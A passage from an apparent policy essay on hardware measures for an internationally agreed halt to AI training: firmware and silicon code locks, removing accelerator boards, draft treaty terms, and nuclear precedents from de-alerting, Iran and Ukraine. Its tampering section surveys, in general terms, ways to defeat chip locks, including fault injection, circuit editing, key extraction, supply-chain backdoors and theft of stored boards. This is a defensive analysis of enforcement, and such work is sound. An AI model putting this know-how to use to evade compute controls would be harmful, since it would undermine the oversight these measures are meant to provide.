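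A plain license is enough for a complete halt. FlexHEG is worth its extra complexity when governments want to stop training but let owners keep earning money from the same hardware.

### The chips already in use

The biggest objection to code locks is that most of the world's AI chips don't have them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, enough for about 200 sites the size of the example. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity will stay outside any hardware controls for a substantial transition period, even if all new chips must have them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider methods that work on existing chips especially valuable.

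A firmware lock is the obvious candidate. The owner of an H100 would install firmware containing the lock, then permanently raise the minimum version that the chip accepts so that the older, unlocked firmware could no longer run. The chip would send an attestation that both steps had happened.

Petrie acknowledges that the lock has weaknesses. It depends on the owner's cooperation, so he suggests making the update a legal requirement or a condition of the warranty or future purchases. If the chip maker signs a firmware release with a serious flaw, chips that have not been updated past that release can run it forever. People with expensive equipment and physical access to a chip could also break the lock, although he thinks such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

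An agreed halt would avoid some of this trouble. Petrie was writing about export controls, where the chips may already belong to someone who wants to evade the rules. At the start of an agreed halt, the operator has at least nominally consented, and inspectors could watch technicians install the update before the chips are switched off. Each chip would then have a lock, whether it went into storage or stayed in its rack, and would keep that lock if someone later stole it.

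But firmware updates do not help with hidden chips, because someone who has concealed a few thousand accelerators will not volunteer them for an update. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The strongest argument for code locks is that they work on chips nobody can find, but that holds only for chips that had a lock before they disappeared. With today's hardware, a code lock would initially reach roughly the same machines as a crew sent to remove parts.

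Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a census of existing chips, followed by a recall to fit some of them with better locks. They expect most chips to be fairly easy to find because a few multinational companies own the vast majority and already keep records for export controls. They concede that complete coverage would be very difficult and that nobody could prove that a government had no secret data center.

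New chips with built-in locks would eventually solve the problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the locks, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. If the firms started in late 2026, the locks would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. That would be just in time for the 2035 pause in the Plan A scenario, but too late for a halt this decade.

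The industry's growth would shrink the share of computing power that comes from older chips without locks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, the unlocked chips would account for only about 4% of the total after four years.

There are two problems with relying on this. First, a small percentage of a huge stock is still a lot of hardware. Even 1% of today's chips would fill the example site twice. Second, the share of unlocked chips falls only while factories keep making new ones. Some longer halts would also stop chip production, which would freeze that share at its level on the first day. Governments that want to rely on built-in locks would therefore have to require them years before they need them.

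### What exists in 2026

Many of the components needed for a code lock are already on sale. CNAS cites the security module in Apple's phones and laptops, which allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run, and chip firms that use licenses to switch features off remotely. Complete locks for AI chips are less developed.

| Technology | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware and rollback protection | On sale, including in the H100 |
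| Licenses that unlock extra chip features | On sale as Intel On Demand |
| Counters for operations and data traffic | In the H100, but designed for debugging and accessible through firmware |
| Offline licensing on AI chips through firmware | Detailed design from 2024 |
| Embedded security blocks | Detailed design from 2025, no working prototype |
| FlexHEG | Designs from 2024 and 2025, no working prototype |

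The last two entries reflect Ansari's April 2026 survey, which rated both technologies as technically plausible. FlexHEG is behind its original schedule. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* projected that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues do mention a prototype of one FlexHEG function, which uses security features of existing chips to let an outsider test an AI model without seeing its inner workings.

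Parts already on sale can't be combined into a lock that would hold during a halt, mainly because they aren't secure enough. Commercial designers rarely plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Ansari thinks that licensing built on existing security features needs only ordinary engineering, but that a version able to resist a determined state still needs research. If Petrie's estimate is right, a government that decided on a halt today could ask Nvidia for a firmware lock and receive a rough version in about three months. Until then, it would have to keep the chips off some other way.

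## The case for taking parts out

A crew can remove parts from a machine today, without waiting for a chip maker to write firmware. The fullest argument for disabling dangerous equipment this way comes from the nuclear debate of the 1990s. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) presented it to a general audience. Bruce Blair had served in the US Strategic Air Command, and his coauthors worked at Princeton.

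On January 25, 1995, Russian radar crews raised a false alarm when they saw a US scientific rocket climbing off the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people. President Yeltsin, holding the electronic case from which he could order a nuclear strike, telephoned his advisers. After about eight minutes, officers decided that the rocket was heading out to sea, with only a few minutes left before the deadline for responding to an attack.

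### A delay that codes cannot shorten

Codes did little to protect against this kind of mistake. Most Russian crews needed special codes from the General Staff before they could fire, but codes don't help if the people who hold them are misinformed, rushed or disloyal. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch for three days.

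Blair and colleagues wanted to change the hardware so that nobody could launch quickly, whatever their rank. For missiles in silos, the easiest way was to pin open the switches that let the rocket engines ignite. A maintenance crew would then have to enter each silo, take out the pins and close the switches by hand before anyone could fire the missile remotely. If crews removed the warheads and stored them, putting them back would take weeks.

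A president can send a code to hundreds of silos at once, but if parts have been removed, crews must drive to each silo and reinstall them, even if he orders them to hurry. The delay therefore applies equally to a rogue colonel, a panicked president and a thief with stolen codes. Blair and colleagues contrasted this with a 1994 agreement in which the United States and Russia stopped aiming missiles at each other. That agreement had little military value because commanders could reload the targets within seconds.

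Some proposals called for removing parts other than warheads. *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety*, a 1997 article by Blair and the former senator Sam Nunn, suggested taking the guidance units out of MX missiles and storing them inside the missiles' own silos. Russian experts, who said their country lacked storage for so many warheads, were considering removing the battery that powers a missile's guidance system in flight.

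A recent precedent came in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took US bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert in only a few days. Mikhail Gorbachev responded a week later by deactivating more than 500 land-based missiles. But Bush's missiles were already due for elimination under a treaty, and governments were much less willing to disable missiles they meant to keep. Twenty-five years after the Cold War, the United States and Russia still had many hundreds of weapons ready to launch within minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016).

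### Karas's five criteria

Karas, the Sandia analyst, shared the worry about false alarms but doubted the remedy. He judged each proposal by five criteria:

- **Visibility:** the other side can confirm that the weapons are off alert.
- **Expense:** neither side finds the measure, or the monitoring, too costly.
- **Survivability:** the disabled weapons do not become much easier to destroy.
- **Equal re-alerting times:** neither side can get its weapons back well before the other.
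- **Fit with treaties:** the measure does not hold up the START arms-reduction treaties.

He also worried that removed warheads could be stolen, since a warhead in a depot or on a truck might be less secure than one on a missile. The table compares his findings on removing warheads with his findings on disabling a part inside the missile, such as the guidance or ignition system.

| | Warheads removed and stored | Part disabled in place |
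|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for a large number | Hours, or days at most |
| Visibility | Inspectors can check a sample of missiles | Inspectors can check a sample, but may not know whether the missile has a backup part |
| Expense | High: storage, guards and equipment for reinstallation | Lower, though inspections are more intrusive |
| Survivability | Worse if the warheads sit together in one depot | Parts are as safe as the missile they belong to |
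| Equal re-alerting times | Uneven: some Russian missiles carried ten warheads each | Short on both sides, so neither gains much by starting first |
| Fit with treaties | Promising for missiles due for elimination | Also promising, and apparently more acceptable to Russia |

Removing warheads gained the most time, but storing them under guard proved little about whether the missiles were armed, because a country might have spare warheads hidden elsewhere. Inspectors would still have to check that the missiles were empty, and Karas saw little or no benefit, for this purpose, in monitoring the depot as well. Putting the warheads back could also be harder than intended. He cited Blair's estimate that the US Air Force would need years to rearm its whole land-based force because it had too few trucks, warhead bays and trained crews.

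The measures fell short largely because the two countries' forces were so different. The United States kept much of its force on submarines at sea, where Russia could hardly find them. Russia relied on silos, trucks parked in garages and submarines tied up in port. If both sides had disabled their land-based missiles, Russia would have given up far more of its ability to strike back than the United States. The United States also had no truck-mounted missiles to disable in exchange for Russia's.

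Karas also worried about what would happen in a crisis. He imagined two gunslingers who have left their guns with the barkeep. They can still fetch the guns and go outside, but they have time to think on the way. Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a critique from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the two men to race for the bar instead. Each country would practice restoring its weapons faster than the other, and might neglect safety to do it. A country that restored its weapons first could destroy its rival's while they were still disabled.

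Blair replied that neither country would gain much by winning the race, since both would keep enough hidden warheads to retaliate. The US steps he and his coauthors proposed would have left almost 600 warheads safe at sea. Karas accepted that the answer depended on how much deterrence a country thought it needed, and people who wanted a large, ready arsenal would never like the idea.

Survivability is a much smaller problem for AI hardware than for missiles, because a missile must be able to survive an attack to deter one, while an idle accelerator has no deterrent role. Scher and colleagues even treat exposure as an advantage, because other countries can more easily disable chips kept in a few known places if the owner breaks the agreement. Equal restart times still matter. If one country could reinstall its accelerators in a week and its rival needed two months, the rival would know that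 the faster country had a reason to restart first.

### Accelerator boards and network modules

In a typical H100 server, the eight accelerators sit on one large circuit board, which technicians can remove as a unit. The example site has 12,500 of these boards. Removing them stops the site from training AI and from running large models for customers. The CPUs, storage drives and cooling equipment stay, so the site can still do ordinary computing.

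The boards are essential to the data center and attractive to thieves, and each is worth about $250,000 at the price used earlier. Static electricity can damage them, and careless handling can bend the connectors. If 2% of the boards came back faulty, the owner would lose 250 of them, worth about $60 million. An owner might also claim that boards had broken and then secretly repair them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues guards against this by counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

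A small network part is closer to Karas's disabled guidance system. Large clusters often connect their servers with optical transceivers, modules roughly the size of a finger that turn electrical signals into light and back. If each accelerator has its own 400-gigabit-per-second link, as is common for H100s, a server of eight can exchange 3,200 gigabits a second with the rest of the cluster. Scher and colleagues would treat chips in separate buildings as a single cluster once the bandwidth between them passes 25 gigabits a second.

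Without the modules, the eight accelerators in each server can still communicate with one another over their shared board, and an ordinary, slower connection can carry customers' questions in and answers out. The server can therefore run any model that fits in its 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory. But at the speed assumed for the example site, a single server would need about ten years of training to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, and a year to reach 10^23, the lower limit the draft sets for further training of models that existed before the agreement.

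Removing the optical modules would suit a government that wants to stop large training runs but keep today's AI services running. The modules would fit in a small storeroom, and the main handling risk is probably dust on their optical surfaces. Losing a few would cost much less than losing a board.

But the modules are a much weaker barrier than the boards. An operator could buy these standard parts again, and the servers may have other sockets that would do the same job, which was Karas's worry about backup parts. The accelerators also keep running, so the operator could try to train a model across thousands of servers over the slow connections that remain. Scher and colleagues say only that, "using the algorithms of 2025", training needs much more bandwidth than serving customers. Their draft would restrict research into training methods that work across scattered chips, partly because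 such methods would help people train models outside monitored sites.

### What removal offers that a lock does not

Removal works on existing chips from any maker, Chinese or American. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, distinguishes agreements that inspectors could check with existing hardware from those that need major investment in new equipment. An agreement that requires servers to be empty seems to be of the first kind.

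Removal also doesn't depend on trusting whoever designed the chip. If Nvidia built a code lock, Chinese officials might suspect that Washington had a hidden way to unlock America's chips or keep China's locked. American officials would have similar doubts about a lock from Huawei. Either side could settle its doubts only by studying the designs, which chip makers guard closely. With the boards removed, neither side has to understand how the chips work. Removal largely avoids Karas's problem of hidden backups too, because nothing else in a server can do the accelerators' job at close to the same speed.

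Finally, once parts are removed, no secret can restart the whole site. Anyone who copied the signing keys for a code lock could license every chip that accepts them, possibly without leaving a trace. Restarting 100,000 accelerators after removal requires bringing 12,500 boards out of storage and reinstalling each one. That effort grows with the number of accelerators, as it did with the pinned switches in the silos. Stealing any keys or passcodes for the storeroom gives access only to that room.

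Neither removing parts nor locking firmware can disable machines that inspectors don't know about. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough to fill the example site one to ten times.

### What the draft treaty would do with the chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to move its clusters above the 16-chip limit into facilities it has declared to an international technical body, but would not require it to take the machines apart. Each country would also have to supply a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving any of the chips would require two weeks' notice and the body's approval.

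Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would mostly have to move into bigger, guarded sites, although their owners could keep using them remotely. Governments could also buy chips. If inspectors could not tell what the chips in a facility were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors keep checking that they stayed off.

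The 120-day deadline in the draft's main text looks optimistic given the schedule in an appendix. Authorities would monitor all clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they would have until the second year to find the rest. The delay may be tolerable because the largest clusters matter most, but a country could hide many small clusters in that time.

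Scher and colleagues considered going further by having governments decommission the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough capacity to break out. They rejected this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI and thought monitoring could work. Storing the boards would be a middle course between monitored use and destruction. Countries would lose AI services during the halt but keep the hardware for afterward.

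### Iran's stored centrifuges

Iran did something similar with its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, at higher levels, for bombs. Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to cut the number it had installed from more than 19,000 to 6,104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. It could keep the other 13,000 or so, but it had to take them out and store them at its Natanz enrichment site, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would monitor them.

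Iran began removing centrifuges after the deal's formal adoption on October 18, 2015. In the first four weeks, it removed 4,112 first-generation machines from one hall at Natanz, about 147 a day, and 160 of a more advanced model, the IR-2m, about six a day. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* reported these figures from an outside analysis of an IAEA report. Iran also removed 258 machines at Fordow, a second enrichment plant. At 147 a day, a crew would need 85 days to remove the example site's 12,500 boards, though boards should be easier to handle than centrifuges.

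Iran began by dismantling machines that had never enriched uranium. A senior diplomat said in the Cyprus Mail's *Iran starts dismantling nuclear equipment, UN report says* that machines which had held uranium gas were much more complicated to dismantle. Crews also had to work slowly to avoid damaging the equipment, because Iran expected to keep it.

The removed centrifuges went into another production hall at Natanz, on the same site as the machines still running. The deal let Iran take first-generation machines out of storage only to replace failed ones, one for one. In January 2017, the IAEA (2017) confirmed that Iran had also cleared the excess machines from Fordow on time. A later agency report, quoted by NDTV, found that all the stored centrifuges had remained in storage under continuous monitoring. The IAEA (2020) put the cost of all its checks under the deal at €9.2 million a year,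 and monitoring the stored centrifuges was only one of those checks.

The arrangement lasted only as long as Iran wanted it to. The United States withdrew from the deal on May 8, 2018. Iran began to drop its own commitments a year later, and the IAEA (2025) reports that it could monitor the deal as agreed only until May 8, 2019. On September 5, 2019, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would abandon all limits on centrifuge research. Two days later, Iran told the agency it intended to install more advanced centrifuges at a pilot plant at Natanz. The IAEA (2019) found the same day that some were already installed or being installed.

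In November 2020, Iran started up 174 centrifuges in the underground plant at Natanz. Some may have come from storage, but their route is hard to trace. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Finishes Moving First Batch of Advanced Centrifuges Underground* identified the first group Iran moved there as IR-2ms, the advanced model that had gone into storage five years earlier. But Crisis Group reported that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the 174 machines had already been running elsewhere at Natanz, so they had not come straight from storage, although some may have left it in 2019.

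Iran could break the deal's most important limit without the stored machines. By late 2020 it had 2.4 tons of low-enriched uranium, about 12 times the permitted 202.8 kilograms, and had made most of it with centrifuges the deal left in place. An AI agreement that left part of a site running would have the same weakness.

Iran then cut off the monitoring in stages. From February 2021 it kept the recordings from some of the agency's cameras under seal inside the country. The IAEA (2022) explained that the recordings were meant to let inspectors reconstruct what they had missed if Iran returned to the deal. In June 2022 Iran had the equipment removed.

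The inspectors could report what Iran did with its centrifuges, but they could not keep the storage hall shut. Inspectors would face the same limit with accelerator boards stored in a warehouse on the host state's territory. Parts stored abroad are harder to recover. Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, so when the deal collapsed it had to enrich more.

Iran also built new centrifuges. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025), it had almost 22,000 installed by the time of the military attacks of June 2025, more than before the deal, and the attacks destroyed or disabled all of them. Storing the old machines had slowed Iran down for a few years, but its factories could make replacements. A country that has to import its accelerators would find it much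 harder to replace them.

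## Tampering: what it takes to defeat a lock or get around a missing part

Iran could take back its centrifuges at any time because it controlled the hall where they were kept. Restarting locked chips takes more work, because the owner has to find a way to unlock one chip and then apply it to all the others. That second step may be easy or practically impossible.

Unlike a thief with one stolen bomb, the owner of 100,000 halted accelerators can ruin some while learning how to restart them, but needs a method that works thousands of times. Petrie therefore worries most about attacks that can be repeated cheaply on thousands of chips, and less about those that need delicate work or expensive equipment each time.

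*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* sets the security goal of preventing unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. The main opponent is a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. A second, "ambitious" threat model covers a state that openly tries to unlock its own chips.

Spending a billion dollars to unlock 10,000 chips comes to $100,000 each, about three times the price of an H100, so the project would do better to buy new chips. If the same budget unlocked all 100,000 accelerators at the example site, each would cost $10,000, a third of the price of a new one. This comparison assumes that new chips are still for sale. If the halt stops production too, a state might pay far more than the old price to unlock the chips it already has.

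### What an attacker might try

The table groups the attacks that the paper considers.

| Attack | What it exploits | Does it carry over to other chips? | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic flaws | A design mistake, such as a license that works twice or a path through the chip with no lock on it | Yes, to every chip of that design | Audits and several different designs |
| Induced faults | A brief electrical or laser disturbance that makes a circuit skip a check | The method does, but the attacker must repeat it on each chip | Fault detectors, checks at random times, many blocks |
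| Circuit editing | An ion beam that rewires finished silicon | The method does, but each chip needs its own edits | Tiny features and many blocks |
| Secret extraction | Measurements or probes that reveal a key inside the chip | Only if chips share a secret | Store no secrets, or a different one in each block |
| Broken cryptography | A weakness in the mathematics of signatures, perhaps found with a quantum computer | Yes | Several algorithms |
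| Supply-chain compromise | A backdoor added during design or manufacture | Yes, to a whole production run | Audits, and taking sample chips apart |

The likely method of attack depends on the attacker. Ansari expects commercial cheats to look mainly for logic flaws, which they can do without a laboratory. Well-funded groups outside government could also induce faults or take electrical measurements, since the tools are sold commercially. Only states are likely to have the laboratories for systematic circuit editing, and even they could not plausibly edit thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari considers a backdoor in the supply chain the more serious threat from a state. O'Gara and colleagues note that the growing complexity of chips makes a particular security circuit harder for an attacker to find, but also makes a hidden backdoor harder for an inspector to find.

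Ansari also doubts that a security block can be as small as 40,000 transistors once designers add fault detectors and protection against electrical eavesdropping. He is probably right, but even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 2.5% of an H100's transistors. Eavesdropping also matters less than it would on a bank card, because the main version of the block contains only a public key, which doesn't need to be kept secret. The variants that share a secret with the key holders would need the extra protection.

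### Does redundancy favor the defender?

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* claims that having thousands of blocks takes away the attacker's usual advantage, and the arithmetic supports this for attacks on individual blocks. Suppose an attacker can disable one block without harming the chip 999 times out of 1,000. The chance of disabling all 10,000 blocks without harming the chip is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Elsewhere the paper requires the attacker to disable only a majority of the blocks, which would raise the chance to roughly 1 in 150, but most of the chips would still be ruined.

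The attack would also be slow. Even if each edit took only one minute, an assumption that favors the attacker, one machine would need a week to open one chip. A state with 100 such machines could open 1,000 chips in about ten weeks but would need 19 years for the whole example site.

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker's technique improves. If the success rate per block rises to 9,999 in 10,000, the chance of opening a chip rises from 1 in 22,000 to better than 1 in 3. O'Gara and colleagues report that ion-beam tools and electron microscopes are getting cheaper, and that machine learning is improving methods for eavesdropping on hardware.

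A bigger problem is that the calculation treats each block as a separate obstacle. Ten thousand copies of one design share its mistakes, so whoever finds a way to use a license twice can do it in all of them. A break in the signature scheme would also defeat every copy. The paper proposes mixing several designs on each chip. If three designs each had a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 8,000. But designs by the same team, checked with the same tools, are unlikely to fail independently.

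Redundancy reverses the attacker's usual advantage when an attack works on only one block at a time. It does much less against flaws common to all the blocks, and a sensible attacker would look for those first because attacks that exploit them scale.

A long halt would also remove a protection that chips normally get from going out of date. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years, or that owners upgrade every two. Attackers have to start again whenever a new generation fixes the last one's weaknesses, but if chip production stops for five years, they can study the same design the whole time.

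### How real locks have fared

Nvidia's mining limiter shows what can happen to a lock on millions of chips when money is at stake. In February 2021 the company announced that a new graphics card would run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to keep the card available to gamers. Within a month, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on that card. Miners then wrote software that recovered part of the lost speed on later cards. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that recovered all of it, which ordinary owners only had to download. That September Ethereum stopped relying on miners, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

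A license lock has a simpler job than the limiter had, but the limiter failed in the way Petrie feared most, through software that anyone could copy. It first failed because of its maker's own mistake, which protection against ion beams would not have prevented.

Academic attacks on commercial security processors have usually required access to the machine. In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin induced faults that defeated the security processor in three generations of AMD server chips. Members of the group reported in 2023 that they could extract the secrets of a similar AMD processor used in laptops with two to three hours of physical access. In October 2025, another academic team read secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors by eavesdropping rather than inducing faults, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

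These results apply mainly to firmware locks, which rely on one security processor per chip. Suppose that opening such a lock took three hours, and that the operator of the example site had 500 engineers working eight hours a day. They would unlock the first 1,000 accelerators within a day and the whole site in 75 days. The three hours are only a guess from other hardware, because no licensed AI chip exists to test.

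The H100's existing protections were meant for cloud customers who share a machine. Ansari quotes a RAND report which found that these protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that there is limited evidence of tamper-proofing succeeding in practice.

### Should a chip destroy itself?

The most advanced PALs disable the weapon if someone tries to bypass them, and chip designers could copy the idea. O'Gara and colleagues list several ways to do this. A sealed enclosure could detect intrusion, for example with a fine wire mesh or with radio waves whose reflections change when someone opens a hole. The chip could then delete the key it needs to start up, blow internal fuses or physically destroy itself. Proposals for physical destruction include acid, a material that expands and shatters the chip,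 and a thin reactive layer that burns through the circuits.

An attacker whose method works one time in ten could keep trying on the same chip until it succeeded, unless the chip destroyed itself after a failed attempt. The attacker would then lose about $31,000 with each failure, along with a chip that they may be unable to replace.

But a halt is supposed to leave the hardware usable. If each enclosure gave a false alarm once in 1,000 years, the example site would still lose about 100 accelerators a year, worth some $3 million. An owner might accept that loss. A failed cooling system or a bad batch of sensors would be far worse, because it could set off thousands of enclosures together. A rival who wanted to destroy the site could also trigger them on purpose.

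Enclosures also have practical problems. An accelerator gives off hundreds of watts of heat and needs fast connections to neighboring chips, so coolant and cables have to pass through the protective wall. Technicians could no longer open a unit to repair it. Most research on tamper protection has dealt with smart cards and other small, low-power devices.

Electronic tamper sensors stop working when the power is off, and in a halt it may be off for years. Designers could add batteries, or use an enclosure whose tiny manufacturing variations generate the chip's startup key. Cutting into the enclosure while the power was off would change those variations, and the chip could no longer reproduce the key.

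Deleting the startup key is probably the best compromise for an agreed halt. The chip stops working, but its maker could in principle restore it, as the US weapons plant can with a disabled bomb. However, a country that bought its accelerators abroad would have to return them to a foreign company, perhaps in a rival state, and might not get them back. Physical destruction makes more sense for exported chips, where the seller mainly wants to stop smugglers and doesn't need the chips back.

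Ansari suggests a more modest standard, modeled on nuclear inspections: tampering only has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. This would discourage a state that wants to cheat in secret, but not one that has expelled the inspectors.

### Ukraine: the weapons without the codes

The nearest nuclear parallel to a state hosting locked AI chips is Ukraine, which was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, used archives and interviews to piece together what Ukraine's leaders considered doing with the weapons.

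The arsenal included 176 long-range missiles in silos, carrying 1,240 warheads, and 44 bombers with 1,068 cruise missiles. Another 2,883 weapons were tactical, or shorter-range, and had all gone to Russia by July 1992. Under agreements signed in December 1991, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were to decide together on any nuclear strike, using a special telephone line. But Russian President Boris Yeltsin and the marshal who commanded the joint forces had the authority to launch. Yeltsin reportedly also signed a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency.

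Ukraine could not reliably prevent a launch either. President Leonid Kravchuk feared that Moscow might fire missiles from Ukrainian soil and leave Ukrainians to suffer the retaliation. His government wanted a "blocking button", but in April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems, confirmed that nobody could add one without Russia's consent. By September, Kravchuk had arranged to exchange codes with the general in charge of the missiles. This was only a procedure, and it relied on the general to consult him after an order came from Moscow.

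Ukraine did have unusual expertise. The Pivdenmash factory had built 46 of the missiles, the SS-24s, and Khartron had experience with guidance for other types. Another Ukrainian firm, Monolit, had made parts of the Soviet command system, including the locking devices that blocked unauthorized access.

Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to take control of the nuclear weapons on its territory range from six to 18 months. TIME reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to break the codes in six months to a year and believed it was making every effort to do so. Two American analyses from 1993, which Sinovets and Budjeryn cite, put the time needed for launch control at six to 18 months. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* cites Western analysts' estimate of 12 to 18 months to break the codes and take full operational control.

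The Cato Institute argues that the Soviet nuclear weapons left in Ukraine could not have served as a deterrent. It quotes an official US history, according to which the preplanned launch codes stayed in the rocket army's underground command centers while the authority to launch stayed in Moscow. King's College London's *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained on Ukrainian soil* agrees that Moscow held operational control, but mentions recent research suggesting that Ukraine may have found a way to gain it independently.

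These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ukraine clearly had no launch control in 1992, but it could have gained some by 1994. The Russian officers were also talking about deciphering codes, which may not have been necessary. Bruce Blair, a command-and-control expert, thought Ukraine's easiest route was to replace the locks instead of deciphering their codes, by building its own guidance system and blocking devices for the SS-24s.

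Control of those missiles would have had limited military value. Their minimum range was 2,700 kilometers, too long to hit targets in European Russia. The older SS-19s could have hit Moscow, but they used toxic fuel and their service life was due to end in 1998.

The bombers' cruise missiles were more accessible. Crews stored them about a mile from the runways, and the Ukrainian Air Force effectively had custody of both missiles and planes. About 500 of the missiles had PALs, which Blair dismissed as "just gimmicks designed to buy time". That is a much lower opinion of a PAL than the American claim that a national laboratory could not open one, but both could be right because they concern different countries' devices.

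Ukraine would have had more to do after taking control. A 1993 Ukrainian study found that the country could build its own guidance system, enrichment plant and warhead factory for about $3 billion. Budjeryn and Sinovets (2018), in *Denuclearization Again?*, report that the enrichment alone would have taken five to seven years.

Meanwhile the weapons were deteriorating, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. TIME reported that Ukraine had stopped letting Russian engineers service the missiles. Yuri Kostenko, the Ukrainian minister who led the parliamentary work on disarmament, told the Los Angeles Times in 1993 that Russia had suspended the servicing a year earlier to put pressure on Ukraine. That November, Russia's foreign minister said the warheads could be stored safely for another 24 months (Los Angeles Times, *Ukraine Warheads Risk Catastrophe, Russian Says*). He was trying to get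 them back, so he had a motive to sound alarmed.

The locks never faced a proper test. Russian military and CIA reports from 1993 described Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system, but historians have been unable to confirm them. Kravchuk and Kostenko both said their government never seriously considered taking independent control, and the chief of the general staff said nobody had asked his officers to plan for it. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons in return for compensation and security assurances, and that December it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sinovets and Budjeryn conclude that Ukraine lacked the desire for a nuclear deterrent more than the ability to build one.

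For AI chips, the estimates suggest that a lock might delay a technically capable host state by six to eighteen months. That could be long enough for a short halt, but not for a five-year one. The delay would be even shorter if the state secretly did the research beforehand. Its engineers could practice on a few chips in a laboratory while inspectors watched the rest of the site sit idle, and the other side might notice nothing until the unlocking began.

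A lock built into the silicon would at least rule out Blair's shortcut. Ukraine could have replaced a missile's guidance and blocking devices because they were separate units. An owner cannot remove 10,000 security blocks from an accelerator, and making a copy of the chip without them would require an advanced chip factory. Locks that rely on a separate component are more like the missile's, since an owner may be able to replace that component.

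### Theft, spares and substitutes

If technicians have removed the accelerator boards, there is no lock to study. An operator who wants to restart has to get boards from the storeroom, find spares or buy other chips.

Stealing from the storeroom takes force, stealth or a corrupt guard, but no knowledge of chip design. Thieves who took 125 of the example site's 12,500 boards would have 1,000 accelerators, enough to reach the draft treaty's training limit in 29 days. One truck could probably carry 125 boards. A host state can send soldiers to take all of them.

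Using hidden spares would attract less attention. Suppose the operator had kept an extra 2% of boards for repairs and left them off the inventory. Those 250 boards hold 2,000 accelerators, which could reach the limit in about two weeks while inspectors still counted a full storeroom. A code lock works better here if the spares have it too, because a hidden board would then need a license like any other.

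Substitute chips are a problem for both methods. A halted data center still has its electricity supply, cooling and network, so an operator could fill it with chips that nobody has locked or collected. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. These cards are slower, so the operator would need more of them. If each did a quarter of an H100's useful work, 4,000 cards would in theory match 1,000 H100s, though slower connections between the cards would reduce their combined output.

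O'Gara and colleagues propose pairing components, so that each part checks the identity of the parts connected to it and works only with those it recognizes. That would make it harder to rebuild a graphics card for a data center or to put a smuggled board in an existing server. But it would also make legitimate repairs harder, and it wouldn't stop someone from building a server entirely out of older parts.

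### Attacks from a distance

A hacker who broke into the storeroom's computers might open a door or falsify an inventory, but people would still have to be there to put the boards back.

Licenses are data, so an attacker anywhere in the world can try to obtain them, most likely by targeting the computers that sign them. The key holders could protect the signing keys in hardened devices and require several parties to cooperate, but someone who got past these protections could restart the whole site without touching a chip. With a firmware lock, the chip maker's signing key is a second target, because anyone who has it can approve firmware that contains no lock.

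The signing keys are more exposed when some chips keep working than in a complete halt. In a complete halt nobody needs licenses, so the key holders can switch off the signing computers and put the keys in a vault. But if 1,000 accelerators are still running, each with 10,000 security blocks, and every block needs a new license each week, the key holders have to issue ten million signatures a week. No committee can read that many requests, so a machine has to do the signing. Carrying the requests in on a drive keeps the machine off the internet, but the drive can also carry malicious software.

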